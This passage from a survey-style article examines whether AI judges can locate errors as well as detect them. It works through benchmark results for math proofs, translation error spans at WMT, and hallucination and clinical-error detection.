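### Why a near copy helps more than a model answer

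In *LLMs cannot spot math errors*, Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar (2025) tested whether having a correct solution to compare against helps a judge find the error in a flawed one. They used six models as judges and two sets of flawed solutions. VtG contains wrong attempts at grade-school problems, and PRM800K contains solutions to harder competition problems. The judges saw the problem and the attempt either alone, with a reference solution, or with a corrected version of the attempt. Each judge wrote the corrected version itself, using the reference solution and changing as little of the attempt as possible.

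| Average share of first errors located | VtG | PRM800K |
|---|---|---|
| Random step | 18% | 10% |
| Problem and attempt only | 49% | 29% |
| With reference solution | 55% | 37% |
| With corrected attempt | 56% | 40% |

The averages understate the effect of help because they include Qwen2.5-72B-Math, a model tuned for solving problems. Its score on VtG got worse with each kind of help, falling from 45% to 30% and then 19%. The other five models average 50%, 60% and 64% on VtG, and 30%, 38% and 44% on PRM800K.

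The library exercise shows why a near copy can be more useful. A reference solution might calculate the number of shelves to buy in one line, (15 × 24 − 40) ÷ 16 − 6 = 14, and then give the cost as $146. The first number that conflicts with the flawed solution is 14, where step 4 has 19. A judge looking for the first disagreement would therefore name step 4, although the error is in step 3. A corrected copy with the same six steps would have 320 ÷ 16 = 20 at step 3, where the flawed solution has 25.

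Srivatsa and colleagues describe a real case like this, in which a six-step attempt and a three-step reference had no matching intermediate values until the attempt's fourth step. They also trained a classifier to predict when judges would find an error. The most informative feature was how closely the reference matched the attempt up to the error, while whether the judge could solve the problem itself hardly mattered.

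A near copy helps only if the correction is in the right place. Qwen2.5-72B-Math often left the original error in its corrected version and then forced later steps to reach the known answer. Comparing the two versions would then lead the judge away from the error. Knowing the final answer could also mislead the judge, because a solution can reach it despite an earlier false step. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026), which tests judges on physics solutions, includes a warning about this in the prompts that reveal the answer.

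Every attempt in this experiment was flawed, so the experiment doesn't measure detection or false alarms. The method also needs a correct solution to start from, which may not exist for the hardest work.

### Verdict and location from one reading

Pandit and colleagues built Hard2Verify because older benchmarks had become too easy or too artificial. They contrast it with PRMBench, where judges assess every step but, as in C2-Faith, a model planted the errors in correct solutions. Hard2Verify contains 200 solutions, most of them proofs, that GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote for 80 recent olympiad-level problems. Experts spent more than 500 hours labelling the 1,860 steps. Only 42 of the solutions were entirely correct.

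The judges labelled every step as right or wrong. A judge flags a solution if it marks any step as wrong, and the first step it marks as wrong is where it locates the error. Pandit and colleagues publish the share of solutions flagged, but not the share in which the judge located the error correctly. That second share can be calculated from their combined scores, and the results are below.

| | Flagged | Flagged and correctly placed | Gap (points) | Correctly placed, given flagged | Sound solutions flagged |
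|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 94% | 68% | 26 | 72% | 14% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91% | 51% | 39 | 57% | 19% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 80% | 51% | 28 | 64% | 12% |
| o3 | 76% | 46% | 30 | 60% | 10% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 59% | 24% | 35 | 41% | 2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20% | 6% | 14 | 31% | 2% |

The gaps are about as large as in C2-Faith, but false alarms can't be the main reason here. Claude Sonnet 4 flagged only one of the 42 sound solutions, yet it misidentified the faulty step in 55 of the 93 flawed solutions it flagged.

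A more likely explanation is that these solutions offer many chances to detect an error. The 158 flawed solutions contain 780 wrong steps, or about five each, partly because any step built on an error also counts as wrong. A judge that misses the first wrong step can still catch a later one and get credit for detecting the error. The first wrong step did seem harder for judges to identify than the others. Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged 79% of all wrong steps but correctly identified the first one in only 51% of flawed solutions.

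One reason may be that the first error is often a missing justification rather than a false statement. Pandit and colleagues read the output of one open model and found that the model kept accepting claims with too little support. In one case, it approved a step where the solution made a general claim but proved it for only one input. The damage from an unsupported claim may become obvious only later, when the solution relies on it.

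The wording of the prompt also affects the results. When the prompt asked directly for the first wrong step instead of a label for every step, Gemini 2.5 Pro located about as many errors (53%), but its false-alarm rate rose from 19% to 48%. GPT-5 located fewer errors, 63% instead of 68%. Labelling every step didn't help all the weaker models, and some did worse.

Process reward models had the largest gaps between detecting and locating errors. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B flagged 78% of flawed solutions and located the first error in 28%. It also flagged 44% of sound solutions. Skywork-PRM-7B had a gap of 90 points, but only because it flagged almost everything, including 82% of sound solutions.

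### Checking proofs in 2026

*FaithSieve* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested newer judges on proofs written by GPT-4o. Doctoral students in mathematics marked the first step that broke each flawed proof. Of the 350 olympiad-style proofs, 197 were flawed, as were 70 of the 200 university-level ones.

They report how often each judge's verdict was right and how often its full answer, including the error's location, was right. The two scores can differ only when a judge flags a flawed proof but names the wrong step, so dividing the difference by the share of proofs that are flawed gives the detection-localization gap.

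| | Verdict right, olympiad | Verdict and location right, olympiad | Gap, olympiad (points) | Gap, university (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 88% | 72% | 28 | 34 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83% | 71% | 21 | 21 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89% | 72% | 31 | 36 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 71% | 48% | 41 | 29 |
| GLM-5.1 | 79% | 58% | 37 | 27 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 76% | 54% | 40 | 44 |

GPT-5.4 flagged 189 of the 197 flawed olympiad proofs and located the error in 133. It also flagged 22% of the sound ones. These results probably understate what the models can do, because the prompt allowed only a step number or "correct" as a reply. On the university proofs, Wang and colleagues also capped the reply at 64 tokens (word fragments), which left almost no room for reasoning.

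The gap also depends on the kind of mathematics. GPT-5.4 gave a correct verdict but the wrong location in none of 40 abstract algebra proofs and in 10 of 30 convex analysis proofs. These samples are small, and the share of flawed proofs may differ between subjects.

Wang and colleagues then built a system that breaks each step into smaller inferences and checks the suspicious ones with Lean, a program that verifies formal proofs. With GPT-5.4, this reduced the gap from 28 to 22 points on olympiad proofs and from 34 to 23 on university ones. False alarms also fell by more than half. Location was still the largest source of error. In a separate test, the system used 137 times as many tokens per problem.

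Kong and colleagues gave judges much more room to reason. They used 888 proofs at undergraduate and doctoral-exam level, keeping those on which a model's repeated checks had disagreed. Another model compared each judge's verdict and justification with an expert's analysis. The stricter score counts a rejection only if the judge's location and reason for the error agree well enough with the expert's.

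At its highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.5 rejected 73% of the invalid proofs, but only 55% with an acceptable justification. Some of that 18-point difference will be cases where it found the right place but misdescribed the problem. Claude Opus 4.8 dropped only 3 points, from 38% to 35%, partly because it rejected so few proofs. But about 92% of its rejections also had an acceptable justification, compared with 75% of GPT-5.5's. It wrongly rejected 4% of valid proofs, compared with 21% for GPT-5.5.

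### Reasoning models and longer solutions

Reasoning models are much better at locating errors, but the gap between detection and location scores doesn't always show it. On Hard2Verify, GPT-4.1 is the only judge in the table that doesn't reason before answering. It has the smallest gap because it flags only a fifth of the flawed solutions. GPT-5's gap is almost twice as large, although it locates the error correctly in 72% of the solutions it flags, compared with 31% for GPT-4.1.

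Extra reasoning also seems to help within a single model. In Pandit and colleagues' tests, raising gpt-oss-120B from low to high reasoning effort increased its score for labelling individual steps from 61 to 75. Taking a majority vote over several quick judgments by the smaller gpt-oss-20B made almost no difference.

On grade-school problems, any gap between how well AI judges detect errors and how well they locate them must now be small. On olympiad problems and harder proofs, good judges from 2025 and the first half of 2026 still pointed to the wrong step for roughly a quarter to two-fifths of the errors they flagged. Judges released since then may do better.

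It is less clear whether the gap grows with the length of the solution. Srivatsa and colleagues attribute the lower scores on PRM800K to its longer solutions, which average 13.3 steps, versus 5.9 for the grade-school problems. But the PRM800K problems are also harder, and a random guess at the error's location is less likely to be right when there are more steps. Difficulty evidently matters apart from length. In ProcessBench, flawed solutions from the two hardest sources are almost equally long, at 8.9 and 8.6 steps, but o1-mini located 80% of the errors in the first and 75% in the second.

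Length may matter most when a judge has to give a single answer for the whole solution. The bracket puzzles in Tyen and colleagues' set had by far the longest solutions, averaging 24.5 steps. GPT-4 answered correctly on 17% of them when it gave a single answer, and on 44% of a smaller sample when asked about each step.

The toy model from the previous section predicts only a modest effect. Doubling a solution from 10 steps to 20, with the false-alarm rate held at 21%, raises the gap from 12 points to 14 and lowers detection from 59% to 51%. If the judge instead keeps the same threshold, the extra steps cause more false alarms and the gap grows faster. None of these studies ran a proper test, which would compare short and long solutions to equally difficult problems and report detection, location and false alarms for each.

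## Marking the wrong words in a translation

When a judge checks a worked solution, it picks from a numbered list of steps. A translation has no such list, so the judge must also decide where an error begins and ends. Researchers have measured this in translation for longer than in any other field, mostly through contests at the yearly Conference on Machine Translation (WMT).

Quality estimation means judging a translation against its source text, without a reference translation. A sentence-level system scores the whole sentence. A word-level system labels each word OK or BAD, and a span-level system marks spans and gives each one a severity. WMT added a contest for marking spans in 2023, according to *TTLab at AlexandriaX-2026* (2026). WMT now calls its units segments, because many are several sentences long.

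### From marked spans to a score

The labels come from human annotators. Under Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), they mark every wrong span and give it a category, such as mistranslation or punctuation, and a severity. An error is major if it changes or obscures the message and minor if it doesn't. The segment's score is calculated from these marks, so annotators don't rate the segment as a whole. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) describes a version in which 1 point is generally deducted for each minor error and 5 for each major error.

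A newer scheme, error span annotation (ESA), drops the categories. The annotator marks each error span, assigns it a severity, and then rates the translation on a slider from 0 (broken) to 100 (perfect).

In an invented example, the German sentence "Der Zug fährt um halb neun ab, bitte seien Sie pünktlich" becomes "The train leaves at half past nine, please be punctually", but *halb neun* means half past eight. An annotator marks "half past nine" as a major mistranslation and "punctually" as a minor grammar error, so the MQM score is −6. WMT (2026) converts spans into a score out of 100 by subtracting 10 points for a major error and 2.5 for a minor one, which gives 87.5. That seems high for a translation that would make someone miss their train. An annotator who marked the same two errors could give a much lower score with the ESA slider.

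### How systems produce spans

One approach is to train a tagger on human error labels. The best-known tagger, xCOMET, marks each piece of the translation as correct or as an error of some severity, and joins neighbouring errors into a span. It also gives the whole segment a score. Its largest version, xCOMET-XXL, has 10.7 billion parameters.

The other approach is to have a language model list the errors. GEMBA-MQM gives GPT-4 a few example annotations and asks it to mark MQM errors without a reference translation. AutoMQM, another 2023 prompting method, also asks for a list of errors with their categories and severities, then calculates the score from the list.

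A list of errors can leave their location unclear. If a model reports that "the" is wrong, and the word occurs five times, the reader can't tell which one is wrong. In *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval*, Juraska, Domhan and colleagues (2025) trained a model to quote the surrounding text along with each error, so that the span is unambiguous. A team called AIP instead had OpenAI's o3 put numbered tags around the errors in the translation itself. Where the translation left something out, the model inserted an empty tag.

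Some systems, such as the one in *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026), derive the error spans, score and verdict from a single list of errors. That system calls a segment error-free if its list is empty. In *Pterodactyl*, Garland and Berger (2026) instead chose a prompt that asks GPT-5.4 for a quality score but not for any errors or reasons, partly to keep costs down. Their system can produce a verdict by applying a threshold to the score, but it can't locate errors.

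### How boundaries and blank segments move the score

At WMT25, the main measure for spans was character-level F1. In the train example, the annotator marked 24 characters: 14 in "half past nine" and 10 in "punctually". Suppose a judge marks "punctually" as a minor error but only "nine" as a major one, since changing that word alone would correct the time. All 14 characters it marked fall inside the annotator's spans, so its precision is 1. Its recall is 14/24, or 0.58, and the tighter boundary lowers its F1 from 1 to 0.74.

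Characters that both sides marked but with different severities earn half credit. If the judge calls "punctually" a major error, those 10 characters count as 5, and its F1 drops to 0.47 even though it found both errors.

Counting characters also gives long spans more weight than short ones, whatever their importance. For 2026, WMT chose a measure that pairs up the spans, calculates how much of each the overlap covers, and weights major errors four times as heavily as minor ones. The judge that marked "nine" and got both severities right would have a recall of 0.43 and an F1 of 0.60 on this measure. The tighter boundary lowers its score more here because it's on the major error.

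Segments without errors cause a different problem. If 8 of 10 segments have no errors, a judge that marks nothing gets an F1 of 0 when all characters are pooled, but could get 0.8 when F1 is averaged over segments, if a segment correctly left unmarked counts as 1. *Beyond Prompts* (2026) warns that averaging over segments can overstate the performance of systems that miss many errors. *Constrained Tagging for Span Labeling* (2026) avoids the problem by keeping only the 867 translations with at least one error, so it can't measure false alarms on error-free translations.

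### The 2025 contest

WMT25 covered 16 language pairs, most from English into languages ranging from Czech to Maasai. The organizers chose difficult texts from news, short stories, social media posts and speech transcripts, and used output from about 20 translation systems for each pair. Annotators used MQM for two pairs and ESA for the other 14, where each translation had a second, independent annotation.

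Juraska and colleagues' span model, GemSpanEval, had the highest pooled F1 averaged over all 16 pairs, at 13.5 out of 100. xCOMET-XXL scored 12.6 and AIP scored 11.6. AutoLQA, a fine-tuned GPT model from the company Phrase, scored 9.1.

The next table compares these systems with the second annotator on the 14 language pairs that had one, using averages of the published scores. It separates Egyptian Arabic, Bhojpuri, Maasai and Serbian because many translations into these languages failed completely, for example by using the wrong dialect or script, and an annotator may then mark the whole segment.

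| F1 against the first annotator | Pooled, 10 other pairs | Pooled, 4 pairs with many failures | Averaged over segments, all 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GemSpanEval | 10 | 20 | 13 |
| xCOMET-XXL | 11 | 14 | 16 |
| AIP | 11 | 13 | 31 |
| AutoLQA | 6 | 14 | 16 |
| Second annotator | 27 | 72 | 68 |

Lavie and colleagues give the second annotator's overall pooled average as 47.5, but the 14 scores they list average 40.0.

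They also describe AIP as having high recall and low precision, and the other systems as more conservative. This is probably backwards, because the precision and recall columns appear to be swapped. For Egyptian Arabic, they list a precision of 2.5% and a recall of 30.4% for AIP, which would mean it marked 12 times as many characters as the annotators, who had often marked entire segments. With the columns exchanged, AIP marked a twelfth as many, which makes sense for a system instructed to mark only the shortest wrong piece of text. Swapping the columns doesn't change F1.

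If the columns are swapped, AIP marked about half as many characters as the annotators in English–Czech, and xCOMET-XXL marked about three times as many as the annotators. That would also help explain why AIP does much better when F1 is averaged over segments, since a system that marks less text leaves more error-free segments unmarked.

*In the Blind* (2026) also found that xCOMET marks too much. It tested xCOMET on 542 WMT25 documents, using the translation that people had rated best. All had at least one human mark. xCOMET marked 4,433 spans, while people marked 1,874. It found 46% of the human spans, but only 20% of its marks overlapped a human span.

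### Are good scorers good at marking spans?

The 2025 results can't answer this question because hardly any systems entered both contests. AutoLQA is the only one listed by name in both, and it did poorly in both. In the scoring contest, it got 40% on the segment-level measure for the 14 language pairs with references. This measure is the share of pairs of translations of the same source that a system puts in the same order as the annotator did, counting ties.

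AutoLQA's result is about what random ordering would achieve. One baseline sees only the source text, so it has to give every translation of that text the same score. It was right for 19% of pairs, which should be the share the annotators had tied. Ordering the other 81% at random would get half of them right, or about 40% of all pairs. Giving too many identical scores may have lowered AutoLQA's result, since it did better at ranking whole translation systems.

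Even the best systems weren't far above this level. YiSi-1, an older metric that compares the translation with a reference, got 56%, and GPT-4.1 got 49%. Because the systems also judged individual segments poorly, the low span scores of 2025 aren't a clear case of judges detecting errors they can't locate.

Some indirect evidence suggests that the two skills can go together. Juraska and colleagues built separate systems for the two contests from the same family of models, Gemma 3. GemSpanEval led on spans, while the best version of their scoring system, MetricX-25, got 54%. Another team's system, which prompted o3 for scores, had the best combined result in the scoring contest when it used references. AIP, which also used o3, had the best span score when averaged over segments. But these comparisons are between base models, and the systems built on them differed in training or prompts.

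xCOMET does both tasks in one model, but the number of errors it marks is a poor guide to quality. According to *In the Blind*, the correlation between its span counts and human ones ranged from −0.08 for English–Chinese to 0.43 for English–Russian. For minor errors alone, the correlation was negative in all seven language pairs. These were all highly rated translations, though, and it may be easier to tell a good translation from a terrible one by counting marks.

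WMT26, held in October 2026, was much better designed to answer the question. It covered 21 language pairs and added a third contest, in which systems only classify each segment as error-free or not. WMT converts each team's error spans into scores and verdicts and enters them in the other two contests unless the team opts out. The verdict and the error locations then come from the same reading of the text. WMT measures verdicts with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect agreement, so a system that flags everything scores 0. Machine Translate's *WMT26* gives the subtitle of the organizers' overview paper as "Compact Open Models are Competitive Quality Evaluators".

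However, under the automatic conversion, a single doubtful mark is enough to make the verdict "contains errors", so a system that marks too many spans will also do badly on verdicts. A team could avoid this by submitting a separate verdict, but then the verdict and the spans might come from different readings of the translation.

### How far two people agree

On the 10 language pairs where complete failures were less common, the second annotator's pooled F1 against the first was only 27. It was 12 for both English–Japanese and English–Chinese, where AIP scored 10 and 9, nearly matching the second annotator's score.

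For overall quality, the closest comparison is a test on catastrophic translations, which the first annotator scored below 10 out of 100. Lavie and colleagues calculated how well the second annotator's scores identified these translations, using the best threshold for each language. The table also shows the baseline given only the source text, as a rough guide to how well a system could do without the translation.

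| Translation from English into | Catastrophic verdict, second annotator (F1) | Catastrophic verdict, source text only (F1) | Spans, second annotator (pooled F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egyptian Arabic | 98 | 76 | 78 |
| Serbian | 86 | 8 | 60 |
| Bhojpuri | 78 | 18 | 57 |
| Icelandic | 46 | 26 | 38 |
| Estonian | 24 | 14 | 33 |
| Russian | 13 | 13 | 26 |

The two kinds of F1 measure different things, so the difference between them is not meaningful. Still, when translations were in the wrong dialect or script, the annotators agreed very well that they were catastrophic and somewhat less well on what to mark. For Russian, the second annotator was no better than a baseline with no access to the translations at identifying which ones the first had called catastrophic. People's verdicts are therefore not always more reliable than the spans they mark.

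A low span score is limited evidence that an AI judge is weak, because human annotators also disagree about which words to mark. On the 10 pairs, AIP is 89 points short of a perfect score, but the second annotator is 73 points short. The 16-point gap between them is better evidence of a real weakness than AIP's full shortfall. In English–Ukrainian, where the annotators agreed more, the second annotator scored 37 and the best system scored 9, a much larger gap of 28 points.

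A judge's score can exceed the level of agreement between two human annotators. This could happen if the judge has learned what annotators usually mark and the second annotator has unusual habits. In the test on catastrophic translations, GPT-4.1 scored 54 for Icelandic, while the second annotator scored 46.

Annotators also miss errors. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026) compared WMT's ESA labels with those from its own procedure, RATE, which uses highly skilled professional translators. The RATE labels covered 90% of the errors in the WMT labels, but the WMT labels covered only 21% of the errors in the RATE labels. Some of the extra errors will be trivial or debatable, since RATE has a severity level for such cases. But when a judge marks a real error that the WMT annotator missed, the mark counts as a false alarm and lowers the judge's precision, so some of xCOMET's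 many false alarms may be correct.

xCOMET-XXL and a version of GEMBA-MQM that used GPT-4o covered 81 to 85% of the errors in WMT's labels, but only 33 to 44% of those in RATE's. Someone who had only WMT's labels would think that these systems miss few errors.

Disagreement between annotators also affects the labels for verdicts. When Garland and Berger had two annotations of a segment, they counted it as error-free if its average score was at least 85 and at least one annotator had marked nothing. A segment could therefore count as error-free even if the other annotator had marked an error in it.

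Inconsistent labels may also make it harder to train better judges. In preliminary experiments for *North Small Translate* (2026), a translation model from Cohere, training on human error labels alone improved only slightly on the baseline. The developers suspected that the annotations were inconsistent and used labels from a strong AI judge instead. A model trained this way may be more consistent about where errors begin and end, but it will probably learn to miss the same errors as that judge.

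## Pointing to false or unsupported claims in text

A translation should express everything in its source, mostly in the same order, but a summary or an answer to a question covers only part of its source and rewords it. A judge of these texts therefore has to find the relevant passage before it can tell whether a claim is wrong. Researchers call a claim a hallucination if the source contradicts it or doesn't support it. The judge receives the source and the summary or answer, and returns the hallucinated parts.

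In the strict version of this task, only the source counts as evidence, so even a true claim is an error if the source doesn't support it. That makes sense for a company whose assistant answers questions about its policies, which differ between plans and change over time.

### Three ways to mark the same errors

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RT4CHART*, illustrate the task with a question about the rules of a free trial. According to the source, the trial lasts 14 days, and new users who have verified their identity can extend it once by seven days. The answer makes five claims:

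1. The policy applies to all users.
2. Verification is not required.
3. The free trial lasts 14 days.
4. Verified new users can get a one-time extension of seven days.
5. The trial includes priority email support.

The source contradicts claims 1 and 2 and doesn't mention email support. It supports claim 4, but only if the judge combines three of its sentences.

A judge can report these errors by marking spans of the answer, rejecting claims or describing each error in its own words, and the choice affects its score. Suppose the annotators mark claims 1, 2 and 5 in full, which make up 100 of the answer's 216 characters. The table shows how four invented judges would score if marking any part of a claim counts as rejecting it.

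| What the judge marks | F1 on characters | F1 on claims |
|---|---|---|
| Claims 1, 2 and 5 in full | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Only "all", "not" and "priority email support" | 0.44 | 1.00 |
| Only claim 5 | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| The whole answer | 0.63 | 0.75 |

The judge that marked only the key words found all three errors and raised no false alarms. But when scored by character, it scored lower than both a judge that missed two of the errors and one that marked everything.

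Rejecting a claim can also leave it unclear which part is wrong. Peisakhovsky, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs*, give an example in which the police investigate Philips and let it keep operating, but the summary describes them ordering Amazon to stop. A judge that rejects this claim might be objecting to the company, the authority or the order. Peisakhovsky and colleagues therefore ask judges to describe each error in a sentence. GPT-4o then matches these descriptions to the annotators' own, with a precision of 0.95 and a recall of 0.92 compared with human matching. This avoids disputes about boundaries, but makes the score depend on a second AI judge.

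### Flagging answers and marking spans on RAGTruth

RAGTruth is a widely used set of texts with marked hallucinations. The texts are answers to questions, news summaries and descriptions based on structured data. The name refers to retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model answers from documents found by a search. *Hallucination Span Detection with Input-Side Evidence Alignment* (2026) describes a dataset in which six language models wrote the texts and people marked the unsupported spans, with character-level F1 as the official score.

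Dong, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *SOPO*, trained a small Qwen model to mark these spans. They trained it first on worked examples, then by reinforcement learning on further answers, with span F1 as the reward and hints from a larger model when it did badly. The table compares it with LettuceDetect, an earlier trained tagger, and with a version trained instead on the larger model's written reasoning.

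| RAGTruth, original labels | Flagging answers (F1) | Marking characters (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| LettuceDetect-Large | 79 | 59 |
| Small Qwen model, worked examples only | 85 | 59 |
| The same, after practice with hints | 85 | 63 |
| The same, after learning from written reasoning | 79 | 50 |

As with translations, it's useful to compare how the two kinds of F1 change, but the gap between them isn't meaningful. Practice with hints raised the span score by almost five points but didn't change the score for flagging answers. Part of the improvement may come from learning where RAGTruth's annotators usually start and end a span.

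The F1 score for flagging flawed texts also depends on how common they are. Trulens, an older tool, caught more than 90% of the flawed texts in both question answering and data descriptions, but only 23% of its flags were right in question answering, compared with 67% in data descriptions. Its F1 was therefore 37 for question answering and 79 for data descriptions. Flawed texts must be much more common among the data descriptions, which makes the small Qwen model's F1 of 92 for flagging them less impressive than it looks. Its span F1 on the same texts was 66.

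General-purpose models did worse at marking spans. OpenAI's o3 had an F1 of 52 and GPT-5 had 43. GPT-5's recall was 71% and its precision 31%, so it marked 2.3 times as many characters as the annotators did.

Some of GPT-5's extra marks were probably right. Yu and colleagues report that when other researchers relabelled 408 of RAGTruth's test answers, the number of marked spans rose from 86 to 865. Against the new labels, 91% of the characters LettuceDetect marked were hallucinated, but it marked only 14% of all the hallucinated characters. Yu and colleagues then relabelled the whole test set and found 1.68 times as many flawed answers as the original annotators had. They reviewed only the answers on which an AI auditor disagreed with the old labels, so their labels will still miss errors that both people and AI tend to overlook.

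They also compared two ways of using GPT-4o mini on the 408 relabelled answers. In one, they asked the model for the hallucinated spans in a single prompt. In the other, the model split each sentence of the answer into claims and checked each claim against overlapping chunks of the source, then against the whole source. If any claim failed, the system counted the answer as flawed and marked the part the claim came from.

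| GPT-4o mini, new labels | Flagging answers (F1) | Marking characters (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Single prompt | 0.73 | 0.08 |
| Claim by claim | 0.78 | 0.40 |

Checking claim by claim hardly changed the verdicts but made the spans five times as accurate. The score of 0.08 may be so low partly because some quotations didn't match the answer word for word. Even so, when asked for everything at once, the model could evidently judge most answers correctly but couldn't mark the errors.

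The claim-by-claim system can locate an error because it keeps each claim linked to the sentence it came from. A variant that read the whole answer before listing its claims didn't keep those links, so it couldn't mark any spans. It still flagged answers almost as well, with an F1 of 0.839 on the full relabelled test set, compared with 0.844 for the sentence-linked version.

### Does a correct verdict help to find the errors?

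Peisakhovsky and colleagues collected 1,405 news summaries and described 2,131 errors in 1,121 of them. They tested how well four models from 2024 could locate these errors. The best, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had an F1 of 0.67 when it reasoned before listing the errors. Newer models would presumably do better, but the comparisons between prompts are still informative.

In one condition, the judges saw only the flawed summaries, as if a perfect detector had removed the others. Claude's F1 rose to 0.71 because it could no longer raise false alarms on sound summaries, but it still found only 67% of the errors. Telling the judges that every summary contained errors raised their average recall only from 57% to 58%, and three of the four became less precise. The flawed summaries had about two errors each, so a judge could correctly identify a summary as flawed and still miss half of its errors.

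Asking the judges to list individual errors, and counting a summary as flawed if they listed any, gave a higher F1 than asking them only whether the summary was consistent with its source. With the yes-or-no question, the judges raised fewer false alarms but missed more flawed summaries. Using that question as a filter before asking for the errors lowered the average F1 from 0.60 to 0.54.

The errors that judges missed most often were true statements that the source didn't contain. For example, one summary correctly named Ryugu as the asteroid where a Japanese spacecraft landed, but the source mentioned only the landing, not the asteroid's name. Peisakhovsky and colleagues suspected that the judges were relying on their own knowledge instead of the source. When people replaced such details with false ones, such as the name of a different asteroid, the judges detected 88% of the errors they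 had missed. A better way of marking spans wouldn't fix these misses, because the judges hadn't noticed the errors in the first place.

### A detector that pointed almost at random

Some medical detectors break an answer into small units and check each one, and their designers present this as a built-in explanation of every verdict. *MedHal-Loc* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the units these systems flag are the ones that contain the error. A language model planted one error in each of 300 medical statements, for example by swapping a drug or inventing a survival time, and the 295 with a usable span were kept. A method scored a hit if the unit it rated most suspicious shared a content word with the planted error.

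Large units are more likely to contain the error by chance, so Chen and colleagues compared each method with a random choice among the units that method used.

| Method | Unit it flags | Hits | Random choice | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAVA | Span | 55% | 19% | 37 |
| Entailment model | Clause | 62% | 42% | 20 |
| SelfCheckGPT | Sentence | 81% | 69% | 13 |
| AdaTriple | Triple | 39% | 36% | 3 |

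FAVA is a language model trained to mark false spans. The entailment model is a small classifier that decides whether the evidence supports a clause. SelfCheckGPT compares a sentence with other answers from the same model. AdaTriple, which Chen and colleagues built themselves, turns the text into triples of the form "drug, treats, disease" and checks each triple. Of the four, only AdaTriple did no better than chance.

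In 41% of the statements, AdaTriple didn't extract any triple that touched the error. It can't point to a relation it never extracted, such as "protective against their growth".

Chen and colleagues conclude that detection and location are separate abilities, because AdaTriple couldn't locate errors but had the second-highest average detection score of five methods, an F1 of 0.609. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, partly because they measured detection and location on different items. The detection scores were also low. The top method averaged 0.611, and the third-placed method scored exactly 0.667 on three of the five datasets, which is what a detector gets by flagging everything when half the items are flawed. An average of 0.609 is therefore compatible with very little ability to detect errors, and AdaTriple is better described as a weak detector than a good one.

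None of the four was an ordinary language model prompted to act as a judge. The study included one such model, but it gave only a verdict on the whole answer, so the study did not test whether it could locate errors.

### When the judge can look up the answer

*Eval-Pair Matrix* is the best evidence that judges can both detect and locate errors. For each of 275 questions, the researchers changed one fact in every source passage that stated it. In one case, a 48% rise in attendance at women's basketball games became 35%. Models then answered from the altered passages, and many repeated the false figure. The judges, GPT-5.4, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, checked these answers against the original passages.

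The judges flagged 78 to 91% of the answers that repeated the false claim, depending on which model had written them. The passage the judges cited was almost always one that the researchers had altered, so the gap between detection and localization is about 1 to 5 points, compared with 26 to 33 in *C2-Faith*.

However, the judges cited a place in the source, not in the answer. They also wrote out the claim they thought was wrong, and 71 to 84% of those statements contained the false value. Judges often paraphrase, so they identified the right part of the answer at least this often. A person reviewed 23 of the successful detections and found one with the right verdict but the wrong reason or location.

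Finding false or unsupported claims in text suits a judge that works by comparison. To notice that a figure of 35% is wrong, the judge has to find the passage that gives 48%, so detecting the error also locates both passages. A long proof offers no similar comparison to show the judge where to look.

### Citing the right sentence without knowing that it is wrong

The clinical notes in Zhang and Beheshti's study come without a source, so the judge has to rely on its medical knowledge. In one example, a note gives *Streptococcus pneumoniae* as the cause of an infection, and the corrected version gives *Haemophilus influenzae*. The notes are otherwise identical.

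Zhang and Beheshti score judges by their both-correct rate, the share of pairs in which a judge flags the flawed note and clears the corrected one. If a judge's verdicts on the two notes were independent, this rate would equal its detection rate multiplied by the share of sound notes it clears, which gives the 25% from the first section for a coin flip. The both-correct rate can't exceed the lower of those two numbers, so a judge can't score well by flagging everything. Gemma 3-4B flagged 94% of the flawed notes but cleared only 7% of the sound ones, and got both right in 5% of pairs. Qwen 3-32B had the highest both-correct rate of the 15 open models, at 28%.

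On one English test set, the three models with the highest F1 had the three lowest both-correct rates. GPT-5 mini, which the researchers ran only on that set, reached 42%, compared with 24% for the best open model there.

The coin flip is a harsh standard in one respect, because a model tends to give two nearly identical notes the same verdict, while coin flips are independent. This tendency lowers the model's both-correct rate even if it has some ability to judge the notes. On average, the both-correct rates were 0.73 times what independent verdicts would have produced.

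The published averages allow a rough estimate of how often a judge gets a pair of notes exactly backwards, as opposed to failing to tell them apart. The detection rate minus the false-alarm rate equals the share of pairs the judge gets entirely right minus the share it gets backwards. Qwen 3-32B detected 69% of errors and wrongly flagged 49% of sound notes, a difference of about 21 points. It got 28% of pairs right, so it got about 7% backwards. It therefore told the two notes apart in only about 35% of pairs, but was right in about four out of five of those. For Mistral 7B, the two shares were about equal, as they would be if it were guessing. A score below 25% therefore means that a model seldom distinguishes the notes, not that it tends to get them backwards.

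For the pairs in which a model had flagged both notes, Zhang and Beheshti then checked whether the evidence it cited from the flawed note overlapped with the sentence containing the error.

| Test set | Cited the wrong sentence, average of 15 models | Sentence chosen at random |
|---|---|---|
| MedErrBench, English | 87% | 9% |
| MedErrBench, Chinese | 70% | 28% |
| MEDEC, English | 69% | 13% |
| MedRECT, Japanese | 42% | 10% |

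These rates are far above chance, but they don't show that the models cited the sentence because it was wrong. In 38% of the MEDEC pairs, the models cited both the wrong sentence in the flawed note and its corrected version in the other note, so their choice didn't depend on which organism or diagnosis the sentence named.

In another 32%, the models cited the sentence only when it was wrong, but objected to something else in the corrected note. In some of those cases, the models may have recognized the error but failed the pair because they tend to flag too many errors. The figures also leave out the pairs that a model got right, where it may have located the error more often or for better reasons.

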